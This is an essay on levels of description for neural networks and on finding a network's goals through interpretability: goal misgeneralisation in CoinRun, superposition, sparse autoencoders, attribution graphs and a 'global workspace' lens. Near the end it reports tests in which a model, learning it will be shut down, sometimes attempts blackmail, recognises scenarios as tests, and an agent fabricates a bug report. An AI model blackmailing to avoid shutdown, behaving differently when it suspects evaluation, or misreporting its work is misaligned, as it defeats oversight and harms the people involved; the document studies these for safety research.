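# Levels of description between a neural network's mechanism and the agent it appears to be

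## What Marr's levels and Dennett's stances say, and what they may leave out

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic on stored numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs score well. An observer can describe what the finished network is doing by giving the arithmetic, which is exact but almost unreadable. The observer can also describe the network as people describe each other, by saying that it knows, wants or is trying to do something. This agent-level description is easy to read but hard to check, because an observer who attributes a goal to the network from outside still doesn't know which numbers to examine.

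Cognitive scientists and philosophers met the same problem earlier, with brains and ordinary computers, and two of their schemes still structure most of the discussion. David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system, and Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances from which one can predict what a system will do. Several recent authors think that both schemes lack an intermediate level, coarser than the network's numbers and finer than goals and beliefs. The practical question behind the dispute is how to find out what a network is aiming at, preferably before it acts in circumstances that nobody has tried.

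### Marr's cash register

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) explained his levels with a supermarket cash register. The top, computational level describes what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent nothing. Written as algebra, these expectations are the rules of addition, so addition is the right thing for the register to compute.

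Marr called it a theorem that the rules single out addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that dropped every digit above the hundreds would also follow all the rules (mathematicians call this addition modulo 1000), and it would give the correct total for any purchase below 1000. This error doesn't undermine Marr's argument, but it shows that several different functions can satisfy every condition anyone thought to check. The same problem is worse for trained networks.

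The middle, algorithmic level concerns how the register adds. The register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them in that form. With Arabic numerals, it can use the procedure taught in school, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Binary numerals would need a different procedure, and Roman numerals make addition awkward and multiplication even harder. Each representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to see. For example, it is easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, and whether it is a power of two in binary.

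The bottom level, implementation, is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as a cash register full of transistors, though the materials are quite different. Marr's other example was a noughts-and-crosses program that two engineers built from wooden construction toys.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr thought that some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The eye's physical machinery explains the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb. It isn't enough to explain why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, because few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the two cubes the drawing could show. Marr still gave the computational level priority, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

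Having exactly three levels was not essential to Marr's approach. In 1976, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* listed four, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. Adding a level just above the hardware now would, in a way, restore that one.

The word "level" also misleads. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of organisation. In levels of organisation, the higher level is made up of the lower, as a brain region is made up of neurons. Marr's levels are not related this way, since the rules for carrying digits are not parts of the theory of addition. Bechtel and Shagrir also stress the "why" half of the computational level, which many readers of Marr skip. Their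 example is a group of nerve cells that receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and puts out signals about where the eye should be. The cells compute an integral because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the reason for the computation lies outside the mechanism, in the eye it has to control.

### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, started with a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

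Someone playing chess against a computer could take the physical stance and trace the effects of the electrical input through the whole machine until a reply comes out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is most useful when something breaks, because no other stance lets anyone predict a malfunction. For example, the player could not work out from the rules of chess or the program that an unplugged computer will not reply.

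Someone who has the program can instead take the design stance, working out the reply by following the instructions and assuming that every part works as designed. A design divides a system into parts with functions, and the parts can be large or small. Dennett noted that one can predict the same computer's behavior from a design whose smallest parts are strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. He gives this point only one sentence, but it matters here because it already allows design-stance descriptions at several sizes.

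The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their own designers to predict in this way, so a player could predict their moves only by taking the intentional stance. The player assumes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information about the position, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move. These predictions are precarious, since they fail if the player misjudges the goals or the information, if no single move is clearly best, or if the design has a weakness that no rational player would share.

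Dennett defined an intentional system relative to the strategy of someone trying to predict it, and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. He thought the choice of stance was practical. The machine's opponent would use the intentional stance, someone redesigning it would use the design stance, and a repairman would use the physical stance. In later work he put more weight on the reality of what the strategy picks out. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of his chapter "True Believers", describes his position that beliefs and desires correspond to objective patterns in a system's behaviour. Someone can accept that these patterns exist and still doubt that the machinery inside contains parts corresponding to them, which is a separate empirical claim.

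Marr sorted questions about a system, while Dennett sorted strategies for predicting it. Fully understanding a device requires answers to all three of Marr's questions, but someone who can predict it well with one of Dennett's stances doesn't need the others. They also use "goal" differently. For Marr, the goal of a computation comes from the task, such as a shop's need for correct bills, whereas for Dennett it is something an observer ascribes to the machine in order to predict it. This difference doesn't matter for a cash register, because an engineer built it to meet the shop's need, but in a trained network the goal set by the task and the goal an observer ascribes can differ.

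### What a network is made of

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers $x_i$ from other units, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$: $a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. Training sets the weights and the constant. The output $a$ is the unit's activation on that input. Weights normally stay fixed once training stops, while activations change with the input. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

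A feature is a property that the network represents, for instance that there is a gap in the ground ahead. Researchers once hoped to find one feature per unit. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recount in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that more recent work suggests networks can represent several features with the same units, and that researchers' attention has moved to directions in activation space. To measure a feature as a direction, one adds up the layer's activations in fixed proportions. The larger the sum, the more strongly the property is present.

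A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. In a network that plays a jumping game, a circuit might run from the gap feature, through another for the character's speed, to the output that makes the character jump. (The example is invented. Finding real ones takes a lot of work.)

### The coin at the end of the level

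*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level, a coin lies at the far right, and deadly obstacles, some fixed and some moving, stand in between. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The computer generates each level from a number, so it can produce unlimited new levels and a player cannot rely on memorised moves.

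In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a version of this game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. Each network saw only the pixels of the screen, and the only reward was 10 points for the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The resulting agent (a program that acts in an environment) became good at the game.

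Then the experimenters put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents from several training runs with different random starting points did the same. Langosco and colleagues call the coin the intended objective and the end of the level the behavioural objective. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

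The score alone would have hidden much of this. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies in the path of any agent that runs to the right, and the trained agent's small advantage may come simply from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent would move past a coin without turning back for it.

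Why could nobody tell beforehand? Langosco and colleagues supply a formula for inferring an objective $R$ from a recorded run $\tau$, and it makes the difficulty exact. For two candidates, the coin $R$ and the end of the level $R'$, it gives

$$\frac{\eta(R' \mid \tau)}{\eta(R \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R')}{p(\tau \mid R)} \cdot \frac{\eta(R')}{\eta(R)}.$$

The left side gives the odds between the two goals after watching the run, and the term on the far right gives the odds beforehand. The fraction in the middle is the probability of the run under one goal divided by its probability under the other. In the training levels, whatever gets the character to the end also gets it to the coin, so each run is equally probable under both goals and the fraction equals 1. The odds therefore stay the same however many of these levels an observer watches.

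The same formalism can be used to quantify something close to the intentional stance. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a run is if the system is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the system is following some fixed rule. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that reliably headed for the goal's former location was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable outside toy settings.

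Even with the coin moved, "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the agent's behavior equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates help train the actor, the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible there. In levels with the passable wall, it peaked when the character stood just short of the wall. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, but neither had learned to respond to the coin. The critic's estimates are of limited importance because it plays no part in choosing moves after training. Still, someone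 who looked inside the system for "the goal" and found the critic first would have made a wrong prediction in all 114 cases.

Something in the actor's weights makes the agent move right even when the coin is elsewhere. A useful name for this is goal-relevant structure, meaning whatever inside a network makes its behaviour tend towards one outcome rather than another across changed circumstances. The definition deliberately doesn't require the network to represent the outcome, plan, or want anything. The coin agent's goal-relevant structure may be just a strong tendency to move right, combined with skilled jumping.

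The structure depends on details of the training. Langosco and colleagues found far less of the misdirected running when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere in a level.

### Where the existing schemes strain

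Marr's levels apply easily to the training of the coin agent. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how Hamrick and Mohamed had earlier applied them to another game-playing system. In their analysis, the computational level is the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementational level is the software. This description would also be true of the coin agent, and would be equally true if the agent had learned to go for the coin.

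One can instead apply Marr's levels to the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* argues that only trivial applications are possible until someone has interpreted the network's internals. A trivial application would be to say that the vectors are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm.

The training objective can still be a useful guide. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat it as the natural place to begin a computational-level analysis, since it is the one thing about a network that people wrote down themselves. Language models learn to predict the next word or piece of a word, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. In the paper's example, GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly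 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. This is about as well as top-down analysis can do, but the prediction worked because the objective favoured one answer over another. The coin agent's objective favoured neither goal on the levels it trained on.

Researchers disagree about what belongs at each of Marr's lower levels. Ku and colleagues place circuits, the geometry of activations and the methods that split activations into features at the implementational level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) seems to group the geometry of neural populations with the algorithmic level. Vilas and colleagues describe neurons, circuits, modules and trajectories of activation as different levels of abstraction within implementation. They distinguish these levels from both physical size and Marr's levels, and complain that researchers mostly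 pick one out of habit. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness, divides implementation into three because Marr's single level combines quite different things. These disagreements alone do not show whether the scheme has too few levels or its readers use the words differently.

Dennett's scheme has a different weakness. The design stance relies on knowing a system's parts and their jobs, and there is no such list for the coin agent because nobody designed its inside. Somebody has to find the parts first, and Dennett gave no advice on how large they should be. The stance can still apply in principle to things nobody designed. Dennett applied it to plants and allowed for functions that people observe rather than intend. A gardener who predicts that pruning will thicken the foliage, for example, is using the design stance.

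### When a description counts as a level

New levels are easy to propose, so the proposals need a standard to meet. The philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, held that an explanation at any level faces one challenge from below and another from above.

The simplified parts in a higher-level description must behave closely enough like the real ones. A device that adds correctly except on unimaginably large numbers is an adder for nearly every purpose, but one that can go wrong on any number above 7 probably isn't, however convenient the label. McClamrock doubted that there is a general rule for how close the match must be. The choice of test inputs matters for a network, because a simplified account of the coin agent can be perfect on every training level and fail on the first level with the coin in the middle.

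From above, the description must not lose important generalisations or bury them in detail. McClamrock refers to Pylyshyn and Kitcher for this requirement. Classical genetics meets it, because one can use it to predict how inherited traits will be distributed in a population without knowing anything about DNA, and the same laws hold whatever the chemistry. A full list of the coin agent's weights would fail because it doesn't show what the game levels have in common, even though anyone with a computer could use it to work out the agent's next move in any one of them.

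These two demands are too permissive. "It runs right and avoids obstacles" meets both, yet it is an ordinary summary of behaviour, which Marr's and Dennett's schemes already had room for. A proposed level should therefore also help us answer a question that we can't answer by using the existing levels carefully. McClamrock doesn't require this. He thought that the number of levels has to be investigated separately for each system, so he had no reason to require that new levels be justified against Marr's list. But the recent proposals include the claim that the familiar schemes leave something out, and supporting that claim requires identifying a question that those schemes leave unanswered.

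The coin agent makes this last demand look hard to meet. The experimenters found out what the agent was aiming at by moving the coin, and then by opening the wall, without identifying any features or circuits. They could do this because they had fixed the coin in place themselves, so they knew what to move. For a network trained on much of what people have written, nobody has a list of the things that always occurred together in training. An intermediate description would be useful if people could use it to work out what to change, or to determine which goal a network has without changing anything.

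Three proposals claim to offer such a description. The most developed holds that features and circuits are the missing level. Another uses representational geometry, meaning the distances, angles and shapes that a network's activation vectors form across many inputs. The third uses training history, meaning the data, the objective and the sequence of changes that produced the network's present weights. *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012) is a forerunner of this third proposal, and updates the scheme Poggio had written about with Marr. Two other views add no new level. One holds that the existing levels are enough if people use them more finely, as Dennett did when he let the parts of a design vary in size, and as McClamrock did when he separated the size of a part from the context that gives it its function. The other holds that goals should be inferred from behaviour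 first, because a search inside the network has nothing definite to look for until behaviour has suggested a candidate.

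## The case for features and circuits as a level

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued for a level of description between nerve cells and concepts, which he called subconceptual. Connectionists modelled thought with networks of simple units, and Smolensky placed these units at the subconceptual level because they were too abstract to be nerve cells and too small to be concepts. In his networks, a concept such as coffee is a pattern of activity over many units, each standing for some finer property. For example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee only as it is found in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern.

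Smolensky thought that rules about whole concepts describe a neural network only approximately, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and that the exact laws describe how its units interact. Researchers who study features and circuits want a description that is easier to understand than one in terms of units but still accurate enough to predict what the network does.

Chris Olah and colleagues set out the modern version of this case in *Zoom In* (2020), which is about networks that classify images. They claimed that features are the basic units of these networks and correspond to directions in activation space, and that weights join features into circuits. In one circuit, a car feature draws on separate features for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds most strongly when the windows are above the wheels. They also claimed that similar features and circuits recur in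 different networks. They called all these claims speculative and had the least evidence for the last one. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues count this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks' internal mechanisms relate to their behaviour.

The claim that circuits recur across networks is relevant to McClamrock's demand from above. If every network had its own unrelated circuits, a circuit diagram would be little more than a neater list of one network's weights.

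### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers call such units polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as storing features along almost perpendicular directions, so that a layer can hold more features than it has units.

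A layer with two units and three features is enough to show how this works. Point the features in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

We read a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends in that feature's direction and counting any negative value as zero. When only the first feature is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$. The three measurements are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the reading is exact. When the first two features are present, the measurements are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-1$, so the reading shows the right features but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so none of them can be read.

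The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each one is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%. A network whose inputs have far more properties than it has units can do well by representing them this way, even though it occasionally confuses one with another.

The example also explains the polysemantic units. The first unit outputs $1$ for the first feature and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for either of the others, so it reacts to all three and isn't specific to any of them. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which leaves room for many more directions with much less interference. Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, considers superposition confirmed at several scales, while Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis.

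### Recovering the directions

If superposition is right, someone has to work out the directions from the activations alone, without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it as a sum of directions $d_i$ (each of length 1) from a learned dictionary, with strengths $f_i$ that cannot be negative. In its basic form, training minimises

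$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which penalises the dictionary for losing information. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of the features used, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researchers choose.

The toy layer shows why both terms are necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activation $(1, 0)$ equals both $v_1$ and $2v_1 + v_2 + v_3$. Both sums rebuild the activation exactly, so the reconstruction term is the same for each. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first sum and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature.

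The penalty makes the description sparse, but it also introduces some error. With one direction in use, the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is smallest at a strength of 0.9, although the true strength is 1.

Kelly reports that researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract more than 4,000 interpretable features from a 512-unit layer of a small language model, and millions from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of these features, such as one for the second item in a list, have no everyday name, which makes them a little like Smolensky's subconceptual properties.

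Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the best-known feature to explain what a direction must do before anyone should call it a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. It should respond to the bridge in whatever form it appears, and this feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. It should also respond most strongly to that bridge, not to landmarks in general. Finally, the network has to use it. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that its physical form was the bridge.

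The last test is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the network never reaches ten times the maximum by itself, so the test shows what the feature can do when forced more clearly than what it does in an ordinary conversation. Interventions within the normal range are more informative about the feature's ordinary role. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes one in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

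Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for the property it represents. The distinction matters to someone looking for goals, because showing that a direction affects behaviour does not show that "deception" is the right label for it.

### From features to a graph of steps

Features alone don't explain how a network gets from its input to its output. Kelly's main example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads (components that move information between words) in seven groups with different jobs. Some identify the subject of the sentence, for example, and others suppress wrong answers. Switching off the relevant heads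 removed the ability.

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's commercial models. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) describes that paper as extending Anthropic's earlier work on features.

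The first step is to train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each word position separately. The replacement resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of those parts, using sparse features as the intermediate steps. The next step is to run the model on a single prompt, record which features are active, and hold the attention patterns from that prompt fixed. Each feature's effect on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by a constant, and the total input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Whatever the replacement fails to reproduce is added as a separate error term, so that the totals still match the original model.

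Researchers can then draw a graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each arrow is labelled with the size of one contribution. The full graph is far too large to read, so they delete nodes with little influence on the output and group related features by hand. In an example from the explainer *how a llm thinks*, a feature that promotes European capitals and another that promotes US state capitals become one node for saying a capital. The finished graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by suppressing or adding features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

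The rhyme-planning case shows what this can achieve. The model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Both procedures could produce the same poem. The graph favoured the second, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. These features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. (The blogger ht0324, in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suspects that the carrot tipped the choice towards "rabbit".)

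This is a very small goal, but it is goal-relevant structure. An internal state pulls several words towards one ending, and researchers can replace it with a state that pulls towards another. A reader of the finished poem would have trouble telling which procedure produced it. The graph covers only one prompt and depends on grouping by hand. Because the attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

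### A workspace of unspoken words

An attribution graph describes one computation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a larger structure that many computations seem to share. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read from. They looked for something that functions similarly in language models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

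A language model keeps a vector at each word position, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Suppose someone nudges the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge changes the vectors in the final layer, both there and at later positions $t'$, and so it changes which words the model is likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

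$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

They combined $J_\ell$ with the matrix that the model uses to turn final vectors into scores for words, which gives one direction per layer for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary. An activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention spiders from whatever the model is doing with spiders in one sentence. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

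About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. If superposition holds, they are a small subset of the network's features.

These directions affect the model's answers more than their size suggests. In one example, researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens output. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

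The model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs. To test whether the spider direction simply contains some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did.

A further experiment tested whether the answer depends on the workspace in particular or on any representation of the concept. For 90 prompts, the researchers derived a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a workspace part and a remainder. The workspace part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace in later layers.

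They also repeated the rhyme experiment. After a first line ending in "night", the model planned to end on "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When they replaced the "fight" direction with the "light" direction, it wrote "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which supports the earlier finding with a different method.

But much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They call the second kind of task automatic, and admit that they can't tell in advance which tasks will be.

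This limitation affects the search for goals. If a language model had a habit like the coin agent's running right, that habit might well be automatic. A well-practised habit could affect everything the model does without ever appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might become fixed in this way.

When the lens does show something, it can be useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words. The model then called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and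 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

The model still declined in most runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspicion. Removing so many directions may also have disturbed other things. Still, the lens gave researchers an idea of what to change, which the experimenters with the coin had known from the start. Someone working from behaviour alone could have used the model's remarks about a test to write a more convincing scenario, but would have had to guess which details made the model suspicious.

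Gurnee and colleagues also used the idea to change behaviour. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. In this case, the researchers could identify fairly precisely which part of the network carried the new tendency.

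### Kelly's objection

Kelly doubts that results of this kind will add up to an account of a whole model. He accepts that circuits exist and cause behaviour, but compares a full catalogue of them to a parts list for an engine, which doesn't explain how the engine works. Some of the most important facts about language models are global, such as their tendency to fail when someone rewords a familiar problem. Kelly thinks these failures come from many components interacting, so analysing one circuit at a time can't explain them.

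The objection is even stronger when the aim is to find goals. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that language models use quite different mechanisms in parallel, and that crude rules of thumb persist alongside more sophisticated circuits. A coin agent might have one circuit for approaching coins and another for running right. Someone who found only the first would conclude that the agent wanted the coin. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing which circuit controls its actions when the two conflict, and neither circuit diagram contains that information.

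As a remedy, Kelly proposes what he calls a middle-level theory. It would have to explain why learning to predict text produces such rich representations, and how local mechanisms combine into overall behaviour, including the failures. It would also have to explain when a representation in a network actually contributes to its output, and why some structures appear suddenly during training. He starts from the idea that language models are "large-scale representational compression systems", which compactly store the conceptual structure that language carries. He acknowledges that this idea only partly meets his requirements and does little to explain the sudden changes.

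This diagnosis is reasonable, but the proposed category is too general to help identify a network's goals, because an honest language model and a scheming one would both be compression systems. Kelly is mainly concerned with what kind of thing a model's outputs are and how far knowledge institutions can rely on them, rather than with finding goals.

Kelly also places the missing theory at Marr's algorithmic level. If this is right, features and circuits start to fill in a level that Marr named but that research on language models had mostly left empty. They don't show that he missed one. Kelly does say he means "something broader" than an algorithm, an account that ties together the training objective, the internal organisation and the behaviour. But an account of how several levels fit together isn't obviously another level.

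The workspace partly answers the parts-list complaint, since it is a claim about how local mechanisms combine, with some writing to a common format and others reading from it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging France for China across prompts on topics such as capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The same exchange often worked across questions, though only 76 of 192 trials succeeded overall, or 101 at double strength. They also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay workspace content between positions. The model's rate of reporting a concept the researchers had planted fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while its top prediction for the next word changed at only 5% of positions (2% when they switched off random heads instead). But they haven't worked out what causes a representation to enter the workspace, and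 an account of a model's priorities would need to explain that.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Another objection is that every sparse autoencoder leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part might encode a goal. This reconstruction error is partly deliberate, as the calculation above shows. Researchers can lower $\lambda$ to reduce it, but then more features are active at once and the description becomes harder to read.

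The remainder that a dictionary fails to reproduce could be small and still include the part of an activation that largely determines what the model says. In the workspace experiments, Gurnee and colleagues divided the model's representations of concepts into two parts, and the workspace part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

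There are better replies. Attribution graphs show the error terms as nodes, so a reader can see how much of a particular answer passes through something unexplained. Researchers also intervene on the original model, error included, so a successful prediction about "rabbit" doesn't depend on the replacement being complete. And McClamrock's standard requires only a close enough match.

I think these replies work when someone wants to show that a network has some goal-relevant structure. They are much weaker when someone wants to show that it lacks that structure, because the danger would be in the part that remains unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues take a similar view of their own tool. They recommend it for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, but decline to claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient.

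Barez and colleagues are cautious too. They report that researchers extracted features from models with billions of parameters in mid-2024, so scale alone is no longer the obstacle. But they list other problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. They think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

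Even an accurate lens reading may leave things out. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" is a list, and it doesn't show how the model relates the three. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single word or word-piece. Number words gave particularly poor results in the exchange experiments. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that its working representation of them may not line up with the directions for the number words. If the second explanation is right, a longer list of separate directions might not help, and researchers would have to look at how the numbers are arranged relative to one another.

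## The case for representational geometry as a level

Four is closer to five than to nine, and a network that does arithmetic has to use this ordering somehow. If researchers plot the activation vectors for different numbers, the points may fall in order along a line or a curve.

This way of thinking comes from neuroscience, which has two competing views of how to explain cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains cognition by neurons, their connections and the signals they send each other. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store a memory as a state that the whole population settles into. It treats each state of a population of neurons as a point in a space, and explains cognition as movement within such spaces or transformation between them. Individual neurons matter only because they help to produce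 the space, so a researcher who recorded a different sample of neurons from the same population should find the same movement.

Experiments on monkeys illustrate the difference between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian explanations. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, a Sherringtonian explanation starts with neurons that respond to motion. They send signals to other neurons, which add them up, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. In a memory experiment, researchers measured the dimensionality of a whole population's activity, meaning the number of independent ways it could vary, and found that it was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake. This explanation is Hopfieldian because dimensionality is a property of the population, not of any single neuron.

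Defenders of the Hopfieldian view point out that one can redescribe any circuit as movement through a space, while the reverse may not be possible. That makes their view more general but less informative. To learn about a particular network, one still has to find out the shape of its space and how the network uses it.

### The population view of language models

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the Hopfieldian view to language models. They argued that finding circuits takes too much manual work, and that circuits probably can't explain networks completely even in principle. Their evidence was that some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. This isn't conclusive, since those networks could also keep working because several circuits do the same job.

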